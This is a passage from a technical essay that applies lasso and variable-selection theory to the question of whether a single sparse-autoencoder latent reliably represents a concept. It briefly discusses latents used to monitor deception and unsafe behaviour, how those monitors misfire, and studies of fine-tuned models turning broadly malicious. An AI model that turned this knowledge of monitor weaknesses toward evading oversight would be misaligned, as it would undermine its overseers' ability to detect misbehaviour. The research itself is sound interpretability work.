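# Can a single learned feature be trusted as a model's representation of a concept?

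## What does it mean to say that one latent represents a concept?

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network trained to break a model's internal numbers down into simpler units called latents. In a typical study, researchers search for the latent that best matches a human concept such as deception or refusal, name it, and then treat it as the model's representation of that concept. AI companies already use latents chosen this way. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using latents matched to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts to flag transcripts for review during training.

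The search for a latent that represents a concept is a form of what statisticians call variable selection. This means picking the few variables that matter for an outcome from many candidates. Statisticians have a developed theory of when this finds the right variables and when it chooses more or less arbitrarily among correlated ones. Whether a latent's label is justified depends a good deal on which case applies.

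### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of numbers, usually several thousand in current models. Much of interpretability starts from the guess that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. If the guess is right, researchers can measure the property by checking how far an activation extends along that direction, and can try to change the model's behaviour by adding more of the direction to the activation, which is called steering.

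The guess that models represent features as directions is known as the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its appeal to early word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". They separate a strong version, in which every feature (every property the model itself represents) is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, but it is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a feature is a direction is well defined only for a particular model, a place inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

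One example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers trained linear classifiers to predict from its activations whether a stone was white or black, and these reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 99% when it predicted whether the stone was "mine" or "yours". The researchers had changed only their definition of the concept, not the model.

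Single entries of the activation vector make poor units of analysis, because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: the model has more features than dimensions, so the features have to share. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that this too is still a hypothesis for large language models. The SAE is an attempt to undo the sharing. In the basic form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

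$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix, adds learned offsets, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU step). The output $z$ contains one activation value per latent, and there are usually many more latents than entries in $x$. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$, a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each column is the fixed decoder direction of one latent, weighted by that latent's activation value. The full set of latents in a trained SAE is called its dictionary.

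Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total latent activation, which pushes most activations to zero. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active latents. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. They used it to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

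The SAE training objective favours accurate reconstruction from few active latents. It includes no labels, concepts or measure of the model's behaviour, so doing well on it doesn't guarantee that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case in a footnote. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every point, but it would be of no interest. Many papers nonetheless call latents "features", which assumes that the unit an SAE has learned is a property the model represents.

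### How a latent gets its name

The search starts with labelled texts, some with the concept and some without. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 sets of such texts, with labels ranging from whether a headline appeared on the front page to whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". They ran the model on each text and passed the activation at the last token through the encoder. This gave a table with a row for each text and a column for each latent. The tables had from about 16,000 to a million columns, depending on the dictionary.

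Next comes the selection rule. The commonest is the difference in mean activation. Write $m_i^{+}$ for the average activation of latent $i$ over the texts with the concept, and $m_i^{-}$ for its average over the texts without it. The score of latent $i$ is the size of the gap between them:

$$s_i = \left|\,m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}\,\right|$$

A latent that averages 3.0 on deceptive texts and 0.5 on honest ones scores 2.5. The researcher sorts the latents by score and keeps the top one or few.

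There are several other rules in use:

- *Frequency.* Score each latent by how much more often it is active on one class than on the other, regardless of how strongly.
- *Mutual information.* Score it by how much knowing its activation reduces uncertainty about the label.
- *One-variable regression.* Regression fits a formula that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables, and logistic regression is the version for yes-or-no outcomes. Gao and colleagues fitted one to every latent separately, for 61 different tasks, and recorded the latent with the lowest prediction error on each.
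- *Sparse regression.* Fit all the candidates together, with a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients that sets many of them to exactly zero. This is the lasso, and whether the survivors are the right variables depends on how the candidates correlate.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) modifies the mean-difference rule by first dividing each latent's activation by its average when active, so that a latent isn't chosen merely because its activations are on a larger scale. Kantamneni and colleagues applied two rules in sequence, first selecting 16 or 128 latents by mean difference and then fitting a sparse regression to those. Researchers call this kind of classifier a sparse probe. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues developed sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), using a model's individual neurons, before large SAEs existed.

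Finally, someone reads the texts on which the winning latent is most active and writes a description, or has a language model write it. The description may not match the concept. For the "living room" task, the eight latents with the largest mean differences included one that Claude 3.5 Sonnet described as mentions of living rooms, but also one that it described as objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Descriptions also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an automated grader still gave a high score to an explanation covering every use of "stop". They borrow the phrase "illusion" of interpretability for this.

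The procedure can involve many decisions, as in one well-known study. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after further training on narrow bad material, such as incorrect car-maintenance advice. They compared the model before and after that training on 44 prompts, rather than comparing two sets of texts. From 2.1 million latents they kept the 1,000 whose mean activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the 10 that most strongly produced malicious answers. They named one of these "toxic persona" after reading its top examples. It was the most effective latent at controlling the behaviour but ranked tenth by rise in activation, so choosing the latent with the largest rise would have picked a different one.

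Human expectations can also influence the choice of latents more directly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 latents with the largest rise in each domain and curates them by hand, giving priority to those whose written explanations mention jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or sarcasm. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but the final latents match the researchers' idea of misalignment partly because they were selected to match it.

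### Three claims in one sentence

A team that calls a latent "the model's deception feature" is making at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One meaning is that the latent detects the concept, so it is active when the concept is present and inactive when it's absent. Researchers can test this on labelled texts that weren't used to select the latent. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. But the latent may be a proxy, a variable that predicts the label only because it is correlated with what matters. (Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 to 1.) Anthropic had this problem in its monitoring. Its latents were sometimes active merely because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character mentioned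 it, and the team had to filter those transcripts out.

Calling a latent "the" deception feature also suggests that there is only one, and that a different sample of texts, another reasonable selection rule or a newly trained dictionary would lead to the same feature. Good detection doesn't show this, because twenty latents may detect deception about equally well. Success at changing behaviour doesn't show it either. For example, researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out other structures that may also matter for refusal.

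The remaining claim is that the model uses the latent's direction when it produces the behaviour. Philosophers of cognitive science have long required this kind of use before calling something a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts three of their criteria to language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The third criterion is meant to explain failures. For example, if a model classifies a grammatical sentence as ungrammatical because it treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb, something inside it has misrepresented the word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion on the ground that neither representation nor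 misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. It also objects that tying the criteria to a task makes attributions of representation less general.

Harding's criteria do not include stability. The account starts from the whole pattern of activations at some point in the network, so nobody has to choose among candidates. Choosing one entry from a dictionary of a million raises the question of whether the choice would come out the same way again.

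Detecting a concept and affecting the model's output are separate properties of a latent, though researchers often treat them together. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, which is a reasonable definition but hard for any given latent to meet. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents separately for how well they capture patterns in the input and how clearly they affect the output, and found that latents rarely score high on both. Steering improved two- to threefold when they discarded latents with low output scores. The selection rules listed above all rely on activations on given texts, so on this evidence it is doubtful that the model uses a latent chosen by one of them, until someone tests it by intervening. Intervening can also have the opposite effect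 from what a latent's label suggests. In one of Anthropic's experiments, amplifying a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to search for credentials, because it began to refuse the task.

### Where the arbitrary choices enter

Which latent gets selected depends first on the labelled sample. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a unit that responds to politicians. If the negative examples are all names of people who aren't politicians, researchers can't distinguish a politician unit from one that responds to anything political. If the negatives are random tokens, they can't distinguish it from one that responds to any person. Chance also affects the result. Another draw of texts from the same source will shift every score a little, and when two latents are highly correlated, a small shift is enough to change which of them scores highest. To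 measure this effect, researchers can repeat the whole selection on many random subsets or redraws of the data and count how often each latent scores highest. The bootstrap and stability selection are both resampling methods of this type.

Researchers must also choose a rule for selecting latents, and they usually do so by convention. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares mean difference with sparse logistic regression and finds that regression does better when very few units are kept, but mean difference generally overtakes it somewhere between five and ten units. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four rules for choosing latents for steering (mean difference, frequency difference, the two combined, and mutual information). In one experiment, they built sets of 100 latents from the top 50 and another 50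 drawn at random from roughly the next hundred in the ranking. Over 32 repeats, some of these sets steered better than the true top 100. This result concerns sets rather than single latents, but it suggests that small differences in rank carry little information about what a latent can do.

Liu and colleagues also found latents far down the ranking whose decoder directions were close to the direction a linear classifier had learned for the same concept. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

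The last source is the dictionary itself. It is the easiest to overlook because most researchers download one that someone else has trained. Another training run could have used a different seed, a different number of latents, or a different limit on how many can be active at once. To find out whether a latent reappears after such a change, researchers look for a counterpart in the new dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count two latents as a match when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. Latents seem much more likely to reappear in small dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match rate across five trainings of a dictionary with only 15 latents, while Paulo and Belrose had found a rate of roughly 30% for large dictionaries.

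Published scores can hide this last kind of variation. *Beyond SAEs* averages each method's probing results over nine dictionaries, covering three widths and three levels of sparsity, and selects the best latent separately in each dictionary. The average shows how well the best available latent tends to detect a concept, but not whether the nine selected latents point in the same direction.

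## When does sparse regression find the right variables?

Ranking latents one at a time, as the mean-difference rule does, ignores how they overlap. In a sparse regression such as the lasso, a latent gets a non-zero coefficient only if it improves on the prediction from the others. For a fixed set of variables, statisticians know almost exactly when the lasso recovers the right ones.

### Why an irrelevant variable stays out

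Suppose a researcher has $n$ labelled texts and $p$ candidate latents. Let $X$ be the table of latent activations, $X_j$ its column for latent $j$, and $y$ the list of labels. Researchers normally rescale each column to mean zero and variance one. The theory starts from the assumption that

$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and most of the coefficients in $\beta$ are exactly zero. The latents with non-zero coefficients form the support, $S$, and there are $s$ of them. Finding the right variables means recovering $S$. The lasso estimate $\hat\beta$ is the set of coefficients that minimises

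$$\frac{1}{2n}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

The first term measures the prediction error. The second is the sum of the absolute coefficients, multiplied by a penalty strength $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the coefficients and leaves every variable in. Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008) explain in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* that a squared penalty pushes a coefficient towards zero with a force proportional to its size, so the push weakens as the coefficient shrinks. The lasso penalty pushes equally hard at every size, so it can push a coefficient all the way to zero.

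To see when a latent stays at zero, take the residual $r = y - X\hat\beta$, the part of the label that the fit leaves unexplained. Moving the coefficient of latent $j$ away from zero by a tiny amount $\delta$ reduces the error term by at most $\delta\,|X_j^\top r|/n$ and increases the penalty by $\delta\lambda$. The move is worthwhile only if the first quantity is larger. So the solution has to satisfy two conditions:

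$$\frac{1}{n}X_j^\top r = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j)\ \text{ if latent } j \text{ is in}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\left|X_j^\top r\right| \le \lambda\ \text{ if it is out}$$

The quantity $X_j^\top r/n$ is the covariance between the latent and the residual. For a selected latent, this covariance has magnitude exactly $\lambda$, because the penalty shrinks the latent's coefficient below its true value. An irrelevant latent can be selected if it is correlated with the signal that this shrinkage leaves in the residual.

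Suppose there is no noise and the lasso has found exactly the right latents with the right signs. The residual then consists only of shrinkage, $r = X_S(\beta_S - \hat\beta_S)$. Write $C = X^\top X/n$ for the matrix of correlations between latents, $C_{SS}$ for the part of it among the relevant latents, and $C_{jS}$ for the row of correlations between an irrelevant latent $j$ and the relevant ones. Substituting the residual into the first condition gives the size of the shrinkage:

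$$\hat\beta_S = \beta_S - \lambda\, C_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)$$

The covariance of latent $j$ with the residual is then $\lambda\, C_{jS}C_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)$. By the second condition, its absolute value can't exceed $\lambda$ if latent $j$ is to stay out. Since $\lambda$ appears on both sides, it cancels, and changing the penalty can't fix a failure. What remains is the irrepresentable condition, which has to hold for every irrelevant latent:

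$$\left|C_{jS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\right| < 1$$

When the relevant latents are uncorrelated with one another, $C_{SS}$ drops out of the condition. The correlations between the irrelevant latent and each relevant one, with the sign flipped wherever the relevant latent has a negative coefficient, must then sum to a value strictly between −1 and 1. In general, $C_{jS}C_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients from a regression of the irrelevant latent on the relevant ones, and the condition limits how much of the irrelevant latent the relevant ones can jointly reproduce.

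If there is only one relevant latent, the condition requires each irrelevant latent's correlation with it to be below 1 in absolute value, which is true unless the irrelevant latent is an exact copy. With several relevant latents, the condition can still hold when correlations are high. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) shows that it holds when all pairs of variables have the same positive correlation, which could be 0.9 if the number of relevant variables is fixed. The condition can fail when an irrelevant variable is more strongly correlated with the relevant variables than they are with each other.

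### One general latent and two special cases

Suppose latent A is active on romance scams and latent B on fake invoices. Each is active on one text in a thousand, always with the value 1, and the two are never active on the same text. A third latent, G, is active with the value 1 on either kind of scam. SAE researchers see this relation between a broad latent and narrower ones in feature splitting.

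A and B are almost uncorrelated, since both are rare, and G has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. If a label depends positively on A and B, the sum for G is 1.41. This exceeds 1, so the condition fails.

A label equal to A + 0.8B could be a severity score that gives romance scams more weight. Because G always equals A + B, three pairs of latents reproduce this label perfectly. With a small penalty, the lasso selects the pair with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Rescaling to equal variance makes G's coefficient about 1.41 times as large as in the raw formula, because G is active twice as often as A or B and so has a larger standard deviation.

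| Exact fit to the label | Sum of absolute coefficients after rescaling |
|---|---|
| A + 0.8B | 1.80 |
| G − 0.2B | 1.61 |
| 0.8G + 0.2A | 1.33 |

So the lasso selects G and A, although the label came from A and B. Lowering the penalty gradually doesn't avoid this. In units where A has a coefficient of 1, G enters first, when $\lambda$ falls to 1.27, and A follows at 0.34. B doesn't enter at any positive penalty. A researcher who relied on this result would conclude that the score has no separate latent for fake invoices.

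The signs of the coefficients also matter. If the label were A − 0.8B, the two correlations would cancel in the sum for G, and the lasso would correctly select A and B. So with the same three latents, the lasso can select the right variables for one label and the wrong ones for another.

G alone exactly fits the label A + B, which a researcher gets by marking every scam as 1. The lasso selects G because its penalty is 1.41, compared with 2 for A and B together. The data cannot show whether this is a mistake, because G gives the same predictions as the pair on every text. Collecting more texts of the same kind would not help. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) makes the general point that if two equally sparse sets of coefficients give the same predictions, the data cannot show which one is true. The label A + 0.8B is an example,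 since three different pairs give the same predictions. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) considers a similar example, in which two relevant variables each have a close substitute, and favours reporting all four resulting models.

The lasso does better than a ranking by mean difference if the label depends on A alone. With random texts as negatives, the mean difference is 1 for A and 0.999 for G, so a little noise would be enough to swap their order. In the regression, A is the only relevant latent and its correlation with G is well below 1, so the lasso selects A and leaves G out.

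G is an extreme case because it is an exact sum of the other two. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013) analyzes a more general case, with $s$ independent relevant variables and one irrelevant variable that is equally correlated with each of them. With high probability, the lasso selects the irrelevant variable once that correlation exceeds $1/s$. The limit is 0.5 for two relevant variables but only 0.1 for ten, a correlation that few researchers would notice. A concept that draws on many latents is therefore much more prone to this kind of error than a concept that draws on one.

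### How strong the signal must be, and how many texts it takes

The derivation above assumed that there was no noise and that every relevant latent would be selected, but neither assumption is safe. When the relevant latents are uncorrelated with one another, the lasso shrinks each coefficient by exactly $\lambda$, so it drops any relevant latent whose true coefficient is smaller than $\lambda$. Making $\lambda$ tiny doesn't avoid this, because noise correlates by chance with thousands of irrelevant latents, and $\lambda$ has to be large enough to exclude them all. With $p$ latents and $n$ texts, the largest chance correlation is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$, or about $0.14\sigma$ for 16,384 latents and 1,000 texts.

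This gives the minimum-signal condition, which requires the smallest non-zero coefficient to be larger than some constant times $\sigma\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$. Little of this requirement is specific to the lasso. Javanmard and Montanari note that no method can reliably detect a coefficient much smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A latent with a real but weak relation to a concept may therefore be missing from the result because there is too little data.

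Three papers from 2006 turned these ideas into theorems. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) studied how to find which variables in a large set depend directly on each other. They ran a lasso regression of each variable on all the rest, repeating the selection problem for each variable. For normally distributed variables, they proved that the probability of finding exactly the right set approaches 1 as the sample grows, even if the number of variables grows as any power of the sample size. The proof assumes that each variable depends directly on relatively few others, that these dependencies exceed a minimum strength, and that a condition called neighbourhood stability holds, which is equivalent to the irrepresentable condition. They also showed that this last condition can't be relaxed in general.

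Zhao and Yu gave the condition its usual name and extended the result to noise that isn't normally distributed. Their strong version requires the quantity in the condition to stay below 1 by a fixed margin. With a fixed number of variables, this is sufficient for the probability of recovering the support and signs to approach 1. The weak version requires only that the quantity is below 1, and it is necessary. If it fails, that probability doesn't approach 1, even if a researcher could pick the best $\lambda$ for each dataset in hindsight. They write that the lasso may be unable to separate a false predictor from the true ones "with any amount of data and any amount of regularization".

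When the number of variables grows with the sample, Zhao and Yu prove only that the strong condition is sufficient, provided the true model is sparse and its nonzero coefficients exceed a minimum size. They say necessity was hard to show in this setting. The condition can therefore be called "nearly necessary" for a fixed list of latents, but applying that description to dictionaries much larger than the sample is an extrapolation.

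Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how many observations the lasso needs. For independent, normally distributed variables the answer is a sharp threshold:

$$n \approx 2s\log(p-s) + s + 1$$

In large problems where the smallest nonzero coefficient is large enough, the lasso almost always recovers the support if the sample is somewhat larger than this size and almost always fails if it is somewhat smaller. Wainwright proves upper and lower thresholds of the same form, but with different constants, for correlated variables that satisfy the irrepresentable condition with a margin.

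With 10 relevant latents and a dictionary of 16,384, the formula gives about 205 texts. Enlarging the dictionary to a million latents raises that only to about 287, whereas having 100 relevant latents in the smaller dictionary raises it to about 2,040.

These numbers are optimistic for SAE latents, which are neither independent nor normally distributed. Most latents are inactive on most texts, and a random sample of 205 texts would usually contain no example of a latent that is active on one text in a thousand. Correlation also increases the number of texts needed, even when the condition still holds. Suppose there is one relevant latent and an irrelevant one that has correlation $\rho$ with it. Wainwright's expressions for the noise imply that excluding the irrelevant latent, at the same penalty and with the same confidence, takes $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times as many texts as excluding an uncorrelated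 one. That is 19 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 199 times as many at 0.99. So even in the favourable case of a single relevant latent, a near-copy can be selected over it in any sample of realistic size.

### Good predictions from the wrong variables

Sparse probes often predict labels well, but this isn't evidence that they contain the right latents. The example shows why, since 0.8G + 0.2A predicts the severity score perfectly.

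Tuning the lasso for prediction can make selection worse. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider an easy problem in which only two variables are correlated, so the only variable that should be selected to predict either one is the other. They set $\lambda$ to the value that gives the best predictions on new data. As the sample and the number of variables grow, the probability of selecting the wrong set approaches 1, because many noise variables are selected alongside the right one. A small penalty helps prediction because it shrinks the important coefficient less, and the noise variables it admits do little harm because their coefficients are tiny. A larger penalty would select the right variable in this example, but researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which estimates the prediction-optimal value.

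Good prediction also requires weaker conditions than selecting the right variables. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (van de Geer and Müller, 2012) describes selection as the harder problem. The irrepresentable condition implies the condition that the standard prediction results require, so a lasso fit can have a guarantee on its predictions without a guarantee that it chose the right variables.

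Meinshausen and Yu show that when the irrepresentable condition fails but weaker conditions hold, the lasso still selects all the important variables with high probability, along with a limited number of false ones whose coefficients are very small. This guarantee is useful to a researcher who wants a shortlist of latents to investigate. But it excludes cases in which a few variables are exact combinations of each other, as G is of A and B. It also applies to the selected set as a whole, so it gives little support to keeping only one latent from that set.

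Two models that predict equally well on one set of texts may also predict differently on another. Hesterberg and colleagues illustrate this with data on 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements to predict the progress of the disease. Two of the blood measurements have a correlation of 0.90. They enter the lasso model late, and their coefficients then grow rapidly in opposite directions, largely cancelling each other out. Small changes in the data can change these coefficients a lot with little effect on predictions for the same patients, but predictions may be unstable for new patients in whom the two measurements are related differently. A monitoring system trained on one kind of transcript and used on another runs the same risk.

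### What the adaptive lasso and elastic net repair

The adaptive lasso deals with the shrinkage that causes the problem. It fits the data once, takes the resulting coefficients $\tilde\beta_j$, and then runs a lasso in which each variable has its own penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_j \frac{|\beta_j|}{|\tilde\beta_j|}$$

The adaptive lasso gives a light penalty to variables that looked important in a first fit, so they shrink little, and a heavy penalty to the others. Van de Geer and Müller report that this method, or dropping small coefficients and refitting, often improves selection under conditions much less restrictive than the irrepresentable condition. But according to Javanmard and Montanari, the adaptive lasso's guarantee of correct selection holds only when the number of variables stays fixed as the sample grows. Dictionaries usually have far more latents than there are labelled texts.

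Javanmard and Montanari analyse their own two-stage method, which runs the lasso, refits the selected variables without a penalty, and keeps the $s$ largest coefficients. In their example with two relevant variables, the lasso fails once the irrelevant variable's correlation with each of them exceeds 0.5. The two-stage method keeps working until that correlation nears 0.71. At 0.71 the irrelevant variable is an exact sum of the relevant ones, as G is.

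No reweighting can help there, and the adaptive lasso may even strengthen the preference for G. Suppose the first fit to A + 0.8B is a ridge regression with a very small penalty. It gives coefficients of about 0.55 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.64 for G. After the penalties are adjusted using these coefficients, the total penalty is 4.10 for A and B and 2.14 for G and A, a wider gap than before. If the first fit is a lasso, it sets B's coefficient to zero, which makes B's penalty infinite and excludes B from the second fit. Another approach is to randomise the penalties. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, prove that combining a randomised lasso with repeated subsampling can select the right variables even where the ordinary lasso's condition fails.

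The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty, minimising the prediction error plus $\lambda\|\beta\|_1 + \mu\|\beta\|_2^2$. Its advantage is clearest when two latents are identical. The lasso penalty is the same whether one copy gets the whole coefficient or the two copies share it, so the choice is arbitrary. The squared term is smallest when the copies share the coefficient equally. If the total coefficient is 1, for example, an equal split gives squares that add up to 1/2 rather than 1. The elastic net therefore keeps both copies. For the label A + B, it keeps all three latents if the squared term has enough weight.

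Adding the squared penalty makes the choice no longer arbitrary, but it doesn't identify the true support. In the example, it returns three latents when one or two would be enough. A researcher who reports only the latent with the largest coefficient loses the information about the other latents that the squared penalty preserved.

### Sparsity against stability

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved that, under one demanding definition of stability, no sparse method can avoid these problems altogether. Their 2008 paper, *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gives the proof for the lasso, and their 2012 paper, *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, extends it to sparse algorithms in general.

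Their definition is uniform stability. Train an algorithm on a set $T$ of $n$ labelled examples, remove the $i$-th example, and train it again. Let $\ell(T,z)$ be the error that the algorithm trained on $T$ makes on a test example $z$. The algorithm has a uniform stability bound $\kappa_n$ if

$$\left|\ell(T,z) - \ell(T\setminus i,\,z)\right| \le \kappa_n \quad \text{for every } T,\ \text{every } i \text{ and every } z$$

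For ridge regression, $\kappa_n$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, so in a large sample no single example can change any prediction much. For the lasso, the bound doesn't fall. Xu and colleagues compare it with what they call the trivial bound, the largest error the algorithm can make on an example labelled zero, whatever the training set. They show that, at any sample size, the stability bound of the lasso with $2p$ variables is at least as large as its trivial bound with $p$ variables.

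The proof starts with the training set and test example that give the worst error, and we call the lasso solution on that training set $\hat\beta$. We then duplicate every column, giving each variable an identical twin, and add one training example with label zero, in which the original variables are all zero and the twins have the values of the worst test example. Putting the weights $\hat\beta$ on the original variables and zero on the twins is an optimal solution, with zero error on the added example. If we remove that example, putting $\hat\beta$ on the twins instead is also optimal, and its error on the removed example is the worst possible.

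This result covers the worst case over all conceivable datasets and depends on exact ties. It doesn't show that the lasso will be unstable on a particular table of activations, and it concerns changes in error rather than in which variables the algorithm selects. But the construction resembles a real difficulty with SAE dictionaries. Two latents may be nearly interchangeable on all the labelled texts except one, where only one of the latents is active. Whether the sample includes that text can then determine which latent the lasso selects.

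The theorem does not apply to ridge regression or the elastic net, because both spread weight across the copies of a duplicated variable. Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, prove that penalties which are strongly convex on bounded domains give uniform stability. The squared term makes the elastic net's penalty strongly convex. The lasso penalty lacks this term and is not strongly convex. However, ridge regression and the elastic net keep near-copies in the model together, which someone looking for a single latent wants to avoid.

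### Dependence on how the variables are expressed

A label can be a combination of two variables in one description of the data and of fifty in another, even if both descriptions contain the same information. In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026) measured how much this affects published economics research. They took regressions that estimate the effect of one factor and use the lasso or a similar method to choose among many control variables, then changed details that make no difference to ordinary least squares (regression without a penalty). One such detail is the choice of baseline category. A regression with indicators for 48 states has to leave one out, and ordinary least squares gives the same estimate whichever one it is.

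The sparse estimates did change with the choice of which redundant columns to drop. One study examined whether Black workers in the American South moved into semi-skilled jobs after wartime deaths among white soldiers. Its estimate was 0.548, with a standard error of 0.167. When Kolesár and colleagues varied only which columns to drop, the estimate ranged from 0.242 to 0.657, or about two and a half standard errors. In a study of abortion and crime, there were about three trillion ways to drop redundant columns. Across a random selection of these, the estimates moved by between 1.2 and 1.9 standard errors, depending on the type of crime. In a study of moral values and voting, the change was well under one standard error. Kolesár and colleagues also surveyed 47 highly cited papers that used such methods and found that 76% didn't specify what form the control variables took.

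These findings concern the estimated effect of one factor, and nobody in those studies was trying to interpret the selected controls. But the same cause applies to latents. The lasso penalty depends on the individual coefficients, which change whenever the variables do. In the scam example, suppose the researcher leaves the activations on their original scale and all three latents are active at the value 1. The penalty is then 1.0 for the pair G and A, and 1.8 for the pair A and B. If G's activations were half as strong, its coefficient would have to double, and the two pairs would have the same penalty. If G's activations were weaker still, the lasso would select A and B. Rescaling the columns by a fixed convention removes this dependence on the original scale, but another reasonable convention could favour a different latent.

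The choice of dictionary is a much larger choice of the same kind, because a concept's support is defined only relative to a dictionary. If the dictionary contained A and B but not G, every scam label would need two latents. The severity score would have no exact solution if the dictionary contained only G.

Kolesár and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares unless the number of variables is close to or exceeds the number of observations. Researchers with more latents than texts therefore can't use it directly. They could avoid the sparsity assumption by first reducing the activations to fewer variables or by using a dense probe, but they would no longer be searching for individual latents.

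### Yes/no labels and missing truths

Most concept labels are yes or no, and for these labels researchers usually replace squared error with the logistic loss. Van de Geer and Müller show that the theory still holds with some changes. The irrepresentable condition now applies to correlations in which each text is weighted by $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the true probability that its label is yes. A text with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and a text with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01. The correlations therefore depend mostly on ambiguous texts, and two latents that are easy to distinguish across a whole dataset could still be hard to distinguish on these texts.

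Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the lasso selects no irrelevant variables. As before, it finds all the relevant ones only if their coefficients are large enough. The theorem also assumes that the number of relevant variables is well below $\sqrt{n/\log p}$, which is about 10 for 1,000 texts and 16,384 latents, and that the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Clear-cut concepts can violate this last assumption. If G is active on every scam and on nothing else, G determines the label, and only the penalty keeps G's coefficient finite.

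All these theorems assume that a true sparse set exists. That is a strong assumption for a concept such as deception. SAE training doesn't use the concept's labels, so there is no particular reason to expect a few latents to add up to the concept. Sparsity is doubtful even in fields that rely on it. Kolesár and colleagues devised two tests of sparsity, one of which checks whether the lasso leaves much more of the outcome unexplained than ordinary least squares does. The tests tended to reject sparsity in all three of their applications.

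If the true model isn't sparse, some of the theory still holds. Van de Geer and Müller describe replacing the true model with the best sparse approximation, the one that best balances accuracy against the number of variables. The lasso then predicts nearly as well as that approximation would. This is again a guarantee about prediction, and several quite different sets of latents may come close to the best balance.

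When many sets of coefficients fit equally well, statisticians sometimes define one of them as the true set. Meinshausen and Yu, for example, choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Under that definition, G and A are the true support for the severity score, even if the person who wrote the scores was thinking only of romance scams and fake invoices.

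## Why do several latents carry the same concept?

Much of the overlap between candidate latents comes from SAE training. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations from few active latents, and using one latent per concept is often not the best way to do that.

### Splitting

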